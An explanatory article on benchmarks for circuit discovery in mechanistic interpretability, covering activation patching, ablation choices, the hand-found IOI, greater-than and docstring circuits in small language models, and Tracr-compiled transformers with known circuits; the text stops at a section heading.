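# Benchmarks for circuit discovery: standard toy tasks and models with known circuits

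## What circuit discovery is and why it is hard to check

Circuit discovery is a part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behavior. The goal is to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behavior. For example, given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model will usually continue with "Mary", and only some of its parts choose between the two names. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, with a great deal of inspection. Discovery methods, algorithms that take a model and a task and return a circuit or a ranking of connections, now automate part of the search.

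The circuit that a discovery method returns is hard to check because a trained network doesn't come with a known correct circuit to compare it with. Researchers therefore test these methods on benchmarks, which include a few short language tasks whose circuits people have already worked out and small models built to contain a known circuit. How strongly a good benchmark result supports a method depends on how researchers define a circuit, how they remove the rest of the network, and what they measure afterwards.

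### A transformer as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from other positions, so a head at the end of a sentence can copy a name from the beginning. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process the vector at each position separately and add the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

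Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the computation at layer n like this, leaving out a normalization step:

h′ₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

hₙ = h′ₙ + MLPₙ(h′ₙ)

Here hₙ is the residual stream after layer n, and Attnₙ is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. Substituting each layer's equation into the next shows that the residual stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all components so far. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 both directly, as one term of the sum, and indirectly, through its effect on the outputs of the layers in between.

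A model can be described well as a graph in which each component is a node and each edge is the path by which one node's output enters another. Edges can skip layers, so there are many of them. GPT-2 small, an older model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the number of its edges at about 32,000. The number depends on how finely researchers divide the model, since they can also treat single neurons as nodes, or make a separate node of each head at each token position.

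*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines a circuit C as a subgraph of the model's graph M that is responsible for some behavior. C(x) is the model's output on the input x after the experimenter has knocked out every node outside C. A circuit therefore always runs inside the full model, and its output depends on the values the experimenter uses to overwrite the other nodes.

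### Patching one prompt into its twin

The basic experiment is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation (its output during a run) with a value from elsewhere and measures how the model's output changes. In indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the opening example, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other. The clean prompt in Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to" instead, so the answer is "John".

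Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the procedure into three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component, say a single attention head, with its saved value from the clean run.

If the prediction in the last run moves from "John" towards "Mary", that head carries information about who the indirect object is. The experimenter then repeats the last run for every other head. The twin prompts have the same grammar and nearly the same words, so a component that only encodes that a name should come next has much the same activation in both, and swapping it changes little. The method therefore detects components that depend on the difference between the two sentences.

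The choice of twin therefore helps determine what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several twins for IOI. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary", as above, alters both the name of the indirect object and its place in the sentence. If the experimenter also swaps the two names at the start, the indirect object's name changes but its place does not, so the experiment no longer detects components that track only the place. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones removes the repetition the task depends on, so the experiment detects nearly all the relevant components.

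The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, as Zhang and Nanda did, and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run, as Wang and colleagues and later Conmy and colleagues did, and tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two can give different results. Suppose component C gives the right answer only when both A and B supply the right input. Noising either one breaks the behavior, so the experimenter finds both, but denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two inputs, denoising A restores the behavior, but noising A has no effect as long as B is intact.

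Patching a node changes everything downstream of it, so it cannot show whether a head acts on the output directly or through a later head. Researchers use path patching to distinguish these cases. It patches a single edge, so only one chosen receiver gets the replaced value and every other component gets the original.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

To test a whole circuit, the experimenter has to remove the information in every part of the model outside it. This is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it.

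Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero to show what happens when the component contributes nothing. But later components may rely on its average output as a constant, and removing that constant can break them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps information that is the same throughout, so the choice of prompts matters. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, and detecting that repetition is half the task. An average over IOI sentences would keep the signal that a name has been repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. They took a separate average for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical information at each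 position.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt, often the corrupted twin, which makes it the same operation as noising. Because the model produces this activation on some input, the experiment disturbs the model's normal operation less. However, the result is narrower. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, Angela Merkel is swapped for Joe Biden in a prompt about which country a politician leads. Patching then finds the components that process the person but misses those that represent that the answer should be a country.

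Two researchers who ablate differently can therefore find different circuits for the same behavior without either making a mistake. Resampling picks out the parts that carry the difference between two prompts, while zero ablation also picks out parts that the prompts share. Conmy and colleagues ran one test of their method, ACDC, on two tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a program. ACDC scored poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite earlier work by Miller and colleagues and warn that changing the ablation can also reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

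### Logit difference and KL divergence

A patching experiment also needs a measure of how the output changes. For IOI, this is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Logits are log probabilities up to a shared constant, so the difference equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small averages a logit difference of 3.56 on IOI prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

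The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution. If the full model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the circuit gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Take a made-up vocabulary of three tokens:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | KL divergence from full model |
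|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.79 | 0.25 |
| Circuit B | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 3.00 | 0.11 |

The full model's logit difference is ln(0.60/0.10) = 1.79. Circuit A halves the probability of both names, so its logit difference is the same, even though its most likely next word is "the". Circuit A's KL divergence is 0.60 ln(0.60/0.30) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.65) = 0.25.

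A circuit can have a higher logit difference than the model it is supposed to explain. On the indirect object identification task, for example, GPT-2 small has heads that consistently lower the logit of the correct name, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. KL divergence helps here because it counts any departure from the full model's output as an error, whether the circuit does better or worse on the task. However, it also counts departures that have nothing to do with the task.

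Researchers often rescale the logit difference so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 1.79 on the clean run and −1.79 on the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model and leaves both names equally likely gives a logit difference of 0, which rescales to a score of 0.5, as if the patch had restored half the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise checking the logits of the individual answers. They still trust logit difference most when metrics disagree, partly because components add to the residual stream, and a contribution to a sum of logits is easier to attribute than a change in probability.

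### Checking a circuit without an answer key

All these experiments give evidence about a circuit, but none of them reveals the true one. Ablation can mislead because other components may compensate for the ablated one. In IOI, when a researcher ablates one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that normally do little begin to copy it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backup components compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, which makes the ablated head look less than a third as important as it is.

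There are three ways round the missing answer key, and each rests on an assumption.

- **Compare with a reference circuit**, one that people found and published. This assumes that those people included the right parts and left out few that matter.
- **Build a model with a ground-truth circuit**, by compiling a program into weights or by training under a constraint. This assumes that a method which succeeds on such a model will also succeed on one that came out of ordinary training.
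- **Test whether the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior** when everything outside it is ablated, a property called faithfulness. This assumes that a subgraph with the right outputs under the chosen ablation is the mechanism the intact model uses.

Conmy and colleagues used all three. They compared ACDC's output with hand-found circuits for three language tasks and with the circuits of two compiled transformers. On a further task they plotted KL divergence against the number of edges, reasoning that a small circuit with a low divergence is less likely to contain superfluous edges. They wrote that the hand-found circuits probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones, and are "not 100% reliable" as a standard. For example, Wang and colleagues looked only at attention heads when they found the IOI circuit, but GPT-2 small cannot do the task once all MLP layers after the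 first are knocked out.

Faithfulness avoids that dependence on earlier human work, but it is rarely conclusive. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behavior. It is hard to say whether the remaining variance is noise or comes from a second mechanism.

### What the algorithms automate

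Conmy and colleagues also described the three-step routine people had been following to find circuits by hand. Their example is the greater-than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had analyzed in GPT-2 small.

1. **Choose a behavior, a dataset and a metric.** Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model should continue with a number above 17. The metric is the probability of the endings above 17 minus the probability of the rest.
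2. **Choose the units.** The researcher decides whether the nodes are heads and MLP layers, single neurons or something else, and which connections count as edges.
3. **Patch and prune.** Starting from the output, the researcher patches each incoming edge, discards those with little effect, and moves back to the nodes that remain. Here the corrupted prompts contain a year ending in 01, which rules out almost no ending.

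Researchers repeat these steps several times, with a slightly different dataset or finer units, until they are satisfied. Discovery methods automate only the patching and pruning. Even at these steps, ACDC has limitations, acknowledged in the paper that introduced it. It tends to miss the heads that push against the right answer, and its results vary a good deal with the settings.

The output of circuit discovery is also far from an explanation. For the greater-than task, ACDC returned 68 of the 32,000 edges. Hanna and his co-authors had to form and test hypotheses about each part to work out that early components respond to the "17" and later ones raise the probability of larger numbers.

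The first step, preparing the prompts, is also still manual. Most discovery methods need matched pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. These already exist for IOI, but someone has to write them for each new behavior. Seth and colleagues regard this work as the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely on the same few tasks.

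## Tasks with circuits found by hand

In 2022 and 2023, researchers worked out circuits by hand for three of the tasks that already have prompts: indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than and docstring completion. These became the reference circuits for testing discovery methods. Recovering one shows that a method agrees with the researchers who found it, so it matters how they found it and how sure they were.

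### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it uses ordinary English but a simple algorithm can solve it. The algorithm lists the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random first names, places and objects. On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The right name's probability among all possible next tokens averaged 49 percent.

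Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It is easiest to understand on one sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". (A head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is in the tenth layer.)

1. At "went", two previous token heads record that the word before was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend straight back to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went" instead, because the previous token heads have marked it as the word that followed a "John". Both groups add the location of the first "John" to the residual stream.
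3. At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. (S stands for the subject, the name that occurs twice.)
4. Three name mover heads, also at "to", copy whichever name they attend to. The output of the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Two negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps by making the model less confident, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. The remaining eight heads in the circuit are backup heads.

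| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
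| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

The team found these heads in roughly the opposite order, starting at the output. They used path patching to replace one head's direct contribution to the logits with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names. Patching the three name movers greatly lowered the logit difference, and patching the two negative name movers greatly raised it.

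The researchers then traced the circuit further back using the internal structure of attention heads. A head forms a query at the position it writes to and compares it with a key at each earlier position. The match determines how much the head attends to that position, and the value there determines what it copies. Patching the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries revealed the S-inhibition heads. Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed the duplicate token and induction heads, and patching paths into the induction heads' keys revealed the previous token heads.

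Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads do at each step. For example, to check that name movers copy any name, they passed the model's early representation of a name through each name mover's weights, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where its first occurrence is. To separate them, the team built sentences that change one signal and keep the other, and patched the heads' outputs from those. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause, for instance, reverses the position signal but leaves the name signal as it was. This patch took the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means that the model now preferred "John". Across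 six combinations, a simple sum fitted the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when its signal is original and −1 when it is inverted, and the name variable is 0 when the name is unrelated. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. For the swap above, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, somewhat below the measured value.

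### How well the IOI circuit passed its own tests

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Let M be the full model, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when the experimenter knocks out everything outside circuit C.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's average score, F(C), to be close to the full model's, F(M). The full model averages 3.56 and the circuit averages 0.46 less, so the circuit keeps 87 percent of the model's performance.

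A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behavior. Finding only one of them gives perfect faithfulness. The omission shows up when the experimenter knocks out the circuit that was found, because the full model can still do the task and the circuit can't. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar under further damage. For every set K of nodes in the circuit,

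|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are far too many sets to try them all, so the team sampled. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when they searched greedily for the worst set, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them.

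The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. Removing each head must change the result after some other set of heads has been knocked out, so a head can pass even if others duplicate its function. Every head passed, but the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent of its original value.

I find their comparison with a cruder circuit more telling than any of these numbers taken alone.

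The smaller circuit has 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, and two each of the duplicate token and induction heads. It fell short of the full model by only 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as the 26-head circuit. Random and class-by-class knockouts showed that it was less complete, but the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits. The evidence supports the larger circuit as the better account, but doesn't establish how much it still leaves out.

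Which heads count as part of the circuit is also partly a matter of choice. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. They kept eight of these as backup name movers, using a 2 percent cutoff that they call arbitrary, and did not study them closely. The abstract in the paper's conference listing gives the total as 28 heads instead of 26. A discovery method that returns one more or one fewer backup head may lose points because of where the cutoff was set.

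Still, the explanation predicted that a mechanism relying on repetition would fail when both names occur twice. In such passages, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent.

### How a starting year reaches the late MLP layers

The published IOI circuit consists entirely of attention heads. Greater-than also needs MLP layers, so it tests whether a method can find both. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 different nouns in place of "war". On 10,000 prompts, the probability difference (valid endings minus invalid ones) averaged 81.7 percentage points. A model could score well on this measure by always predicting 99, so they added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the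 year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. It averaged 6 percentage points, which shows that the output depends on the start year.

To find the circuit, they patched in activations from the prompts with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years above 32 then raises the probability of wrong answers too. As with IOI, they began at the output, where the components with the largest direct effect were the last four MLP layers (8 to 11) and head 9.1.

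MLP layers don't move information between positions, so attention heads must bring the "32" to the end of the sentence. Patching paths into the MLP layers revealed seven heads that do this, in layers 5 to 9. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the IOI circuit.

Hanna and colleagues then used the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the model's final conversion matrix to show which tokens it raises or lowers. The path of the "32" looks like this:

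1. The heads attend from the end of the sentence to "32" and add a strong signal for "32" itself at the final position.
2. MLP 8 processes this signal, mainly for the benefit of later layers. Patching its direct contribution to the logits lowers performance by 14 percent, and patching its contribution through the later MLP layers lowers it by 39 percent.
3. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years above 32. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which puts a limit on how long the war can last.

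When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the probability difference was 72.7 points, about 89 percent of the original. When the inputs were swapped, the difference fell to −36.6 points. The circuit is therefore necessary and mostly sufficient under this ablation.

How the MLP layers compare two numbers is less clear. MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and most of them make almost no difference to the task. No single neuron can do the comparison, because each one raises and lowers token logits in a fixed pattern, and its activation only scales that pattern. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the comparison. The inputs to the MLP layers arrange the years in order, which could help explain the comparison, but removing the dimensions that carry this order changed performance very little.

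GPT-2 small also uses the greater-than circuit on prompts where this produces the wrong answer. Given a sentence in which something *ended* in the year 17YY and *started* in the year 17, the model still predicts numbers greater than YY, through the same components. The mechanism is therefore narrower than a general ability to compare numbers.

### How a variable name moves through four layers

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, chose a model first and then looked for a task. The model, which Neel Nanda had trained on English text and Python code, has four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They searched the code for passages that the model predicted much better than a three-layer version did.

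The clearest case was the docstring, a comment in which a programmer describes a function's arguments in order. A prompt looks like this:

```
def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """short description
    :param state: first words
    :param size: other words
    :param
```

The next word should be `shape`, because `shape` comes after `size` in the first line. In a simpler version, where the docstring starts with the first argument, the model was right about 75 percent of the time, but it could have found the answer by counting lines or ruling out names already used. Adding `files` and `obj` in front and `option` at the end makes counting give the wrong name and leaves several candidates after elimination. With these extra names, the model's accuracy fell to 56 percent, compared with 17 percent for a random choice among the six names.

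Heimersheim and Janiak made three kinds of corrupted prompt. One replaces the answer in the definition, one replaces the names before it in the definition, and one replaces the names in the docstring. They patched activations from each into the clean run, first for whole layers and then for single heads, to see where the model needs each piece of information. This gave them the following route:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about `size` to the comma after it, and head 2.0 carries it on to `shape`. The position of `shape` now contains the information that `size` came before it.
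2. At the last `param`, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. It attends to the word that followed the previous `param`, which is `size`, and brings that information to the end of the prompt.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, the argument movers, use the two pieces of information about `size` to attend to `shape` and copy it to the output.

Head 1.4 appears twice, with a different function at each position. A method that reports only which heads matter would list it once, without showing that it has two functions.

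At step 2, both `state` and `size` follow a `param`, so plain induction should attend to them equally, but head 1.4 attends more to the more recent one. The cause seems to be head 0.4, whose attention to the start of the text shrinks as the text gets longer, so its output indicates how far along a word is. Swapping head 0.4's attention at the two names reversed this pattern in head 1.4, while swapping the model's ordinary position information barely changed it.

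The circuit has eight heads. With all other heads patched, the model chose the right argument 42 percent of the time. Adding three more heads to the circuit raised this to 58 percent, slightly above the full model's accuracy. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72 percent. Some heads therefore lower accuracy on the task, and it's not obvious which heads a correct circuit should include.

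The docstring circuit is the least finished of the three. The researchers who found it believed they had most of the core mechanics, but wrote that the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. They tested the heads as a group but did not test the connections between them. The software documentation *Docstring official* notes that they also left unspecified some of the token positions needed to list the circuit's edges.

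### What makes a task usable

All three tasks have a single-token answer, so the experimenter can read the result from one set of logits. With a longer answer, the first token often makes the rest predictable, and a different, simpler circuit may produce the remaining tokens.

This requirement restricts which data can be used. GPT-2 has a single token for "1700" but splits "1732" into "17" and "32", so Hanna and colleagues had to exclude every year that is one token. For the same reason, the IOI prompts use only names that are one token long. The requirement is harder to meet when testing several models, since each may split words differently.

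A task also needs a corrupted prompt that removes only the relevant information. This is easy for greater-than, where the experimenter changes two digits. For IOI, the choice of corrupted prompt has large consequences. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) compares the prompts that use three unrelated names to a corruption that replaces one name with another.

 

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that when the corrupted prompts simply exchange the names, one common measure of importance would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. When the prompts use three unrelated names instead, induction head 5.5 ranks second in the whole model. A discovery method that runs on different corrupted prompts from the original study may therefore miss heads because of the prompts rather than the quality of its search.

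The model also has to do the task reliably, or there is little behavior to explain, and an average score can hide failures. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on 9 million prompts built from the original names and half of the original sentence patterns, and found that it fails for a noticeable share of the names, including "Lisa". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on IOI is 79.7 percent. The original study reported 99.3 percent, but it counted only whether the model ranked the right name above the wrong one. Accuracy on docstring completion is lower still, at 56 percent.

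Small models take less time to analyze. Path patching needs a separate run for every component and prompt, and even on GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues limited their search to 490 prompts to save computation. Heimersheim and Janiak used batches of 50. Both projects began in training programs for new researchers that were too short for a task that takes a year to analyze. The greater-than work started in a sprint run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and the docstring work in a winter program under Nanda's supervision.

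All three teams released their code, so later researchers can start with working prompts and a published circuit. TransformerLens, a software library for this research, has a tutorial that uses IOI as its worked example and includes code people can copy into their own projects.

These properties select for behaviors with a short answer and a clean algorithm, whose circuits are probably the easiest to find, so they don't make a task representative. Redwood Research tried to find more tasks by asking the public, in *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, for more behaviors of GPT-2 small to study. It offered acronym completion as an example.

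### How the three tasks became standard

Conmy and colleagues brought IOI, greater-than and docstring completion together in 2023, when they needed known circuits to test ACDC on. Their table also lists induction and two compiled transformers, one that reverses a list and one that computes the running share of x's in a list. Induction is the continuation of a repeated sequence, as when "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" leads to "ley".

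By 2024, papers on discovery methods described the three language tasks as standard for evaluation. IOI is also one of four circuit-finding tasks in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, which includes simple arithmetic as well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a research competition built on MIB, and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses MIB's tasks to test a new method.

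Researchers continued to reuse the indirect object identification (IOI) task in 2026. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* calls IOI the most common benchmark for methods that locate behavior in a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the task's use on Mamba, a language model with a non-transformer architecture. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a version of the task to study the circuits that form.

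Researchers' reasons for reusing these tasks are harder to establish than the reuse itself, and most of the evidence consists of remarks in their own papers. Conmy and colleagues say they chose tasks by availability. Apart from induction, they listed behaviors for which someone had already found an end-to-end circuit, and there were few of these in 2023. The MIB paper notes that even small models do IOI accurately, and that it has been well studied as a result. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives the one-token answer, the controlled templates and the existing literature as reasons.

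*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* makes the stronger claim that the IOI circuit is the closest thing to a known answer in a realistic language model, because people found it by hand and described the role of each group of heads. That is a fair reason to prefer it to a circuit found by an algorithm, but the IOI circuit also failed the completeness test, and its cutoff for backup heads was arbitrary.

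Personal connections may also have mattered. Arthur Conmy helped find the IOI circuit and Stefan Heimersheim the docstring circuit before they both worked on ACDC, and Alexandre Variengien was an author on both IOI and greater-than. People who already have the prompts and code for a circuit, and remember it in detail, will naturally test a new tool on it first. This is a guess based on the author lists, and it doesn't explain why researchers with no such connection kept using the tasks.

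Popularity can also make a circuit less reliable as a benchmark. Some researchers now use language models as agents to find and explain circuits, and the IOI circuit is widely discussed in the text on which these models train. An agent that gives the right answer on IOI may therefore be partly repeating its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5, when asked about the circuit, described the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the earlier heads, and named individual heads. It also credited the work to Anthropic, although the researchers were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

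## Models built to contain a known circuit

Researchers build models with a known circuit mainly by compiling a program directly into weights or by training a network under a constraint that makes it follow a chosen circuit. Compiled models have the most clearly known circuits but least resemble ordinary language models. Constrained training gives more realistic weights, but it leaves some doubt about whether the network uses only the chosen circuit.

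### A programming language for transformers

Both approaches usually start from a program in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP variable is a sequence with one value for each position in the input. Two variables exist from the start: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. A program builds further variables with three main operations:

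- An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. For example, `tokens == "x"` is true wherever the input has an "x".
- `select` compares every position with every other and returns a square table of true and false entries. Each row shows which positions one position has picked.
- `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence. At each position, it averages the sequence over the picked positions.

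RASP's elementwise operations correspond to MLP layers, a `select` table to a head's attention pattern, and `aggregate` to the head's averaging of what it attends to. Only `aggregate` can move information between positions, just as only attention heads can in a transformer. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Weiss and colleagues used this correspondence to work out how many layers and heads a task needs. They did not compute the weights.

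### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Researchers at Google DeepMind supplied that step with a compiler called Tracr. As Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe it, the compiler works in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take. This list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
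3. It translates each node separately, turning elementwise operations into MLP blocks and each `select`–`aggregate` pair into an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables, and stacks the blocks into a model.
6. It converts the result into the weight matrices of a standard transformer, without the usual normalization layers.

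A categorical variable has one direction for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable has a single direction, and the entry in that direction is the variable's value.

Attention can only average, so some operations need extra steps. To count the selected positions in a row of a `select` table, Tracr adds a special token at the start of every input. One head attends equally to that start token and to the w selected positions, and copies a 1 from the start token and a 0 from everywhere else. The average is x = 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP layer recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. With three selected positions, the head outputs 0.25, and the MLP layer turns this into 3.

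### The fraction of x's so far

The usual example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input a, x, b, x it should return 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. The program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks the x's, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. The second lets each position pick itself and everything before it:

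| | a | x | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row for first token, a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row for second token, x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row for third token, b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row for fourth token, x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third line averages the marks over each row, which gives 0/1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4.

Tracr compiles this into a model with two layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Half of the model does nothing:

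| Part of the model | Writes | a | x | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | token and position | a, 0 | x, 1 | b, 2 | x, 3 |
| First attention layer | nothing | | | | |
| First MLP layer | `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer | `frac_prevs` | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Second MLP layer | nothing | | | | |

The attention head has to divide its attention evenly among the picked positions and ignore the rest. Tracr gives picked positions a score of 1, unpicked positions a score of 0 and the start token a score of ½, then multiplies the scores by 100. Softmax exponentiates the scores to produce attention weights, so the start token gets e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², of the weight of a picked position. An unpicked position gets even less. The start token matters only when there are no picked positions. The head then attends to the start token, because softmax weights must add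 up to 1.

The program also determines the ground-truth circuit. The embedding feeds the first MLP layer, which uses the token. It also feeds the queries and keys of the second-layer head, which use the positions. The MLP layer feeds the head's values, and the head feeds the output. All other edges are outside the circuit. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on this compiled model, which computes shares of x's.

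### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Most weights in a compiled model are zero. Its heads either attend to a position or ignore it, while heads in trained models often spread their attention unevenly. Tracr also reserves a variable's directions in every layer, even if only one layer uses them. In the version of the fraction model that Lindner and colleagues examine, the residual stream has 14 directions. Twelve encode the input, one contains `is_x` and one contains `frac_prevs`.

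This makes the model easy to read. Anyone who prints the residual stream after the first MLP layer will find a coordinate that is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. An interpretability tool could succeed by exploiting this but fail on a model whose variables do not line up with single coordinates. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the coordinates as a simple way to hide this alignment. They also warn that success on compiled models is a minimum requirement for a method, and that some methods might fail on compiled models because those methods rely on properties that only real models have.

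A language model outputs probabilities, and many of its components make some tokens more likely and others less likely. A RASP program outputs a definite answer, so a circuit compiled from one has no counterpart to the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

Finally, a programmer chose the algorithm, and training might have produced a different one. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on the tasks they had written programs for. On one counting task, the trained attention pattern closely matched the program's. Their sorting program needs two layers, but transformers with only one layer reached 99.0 percent accuracy on sorting. These transformers seem to have counted how often each token occurs and used the counts to work out the sorted order, which is possible because the alphabet is small.

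### What compression fixes

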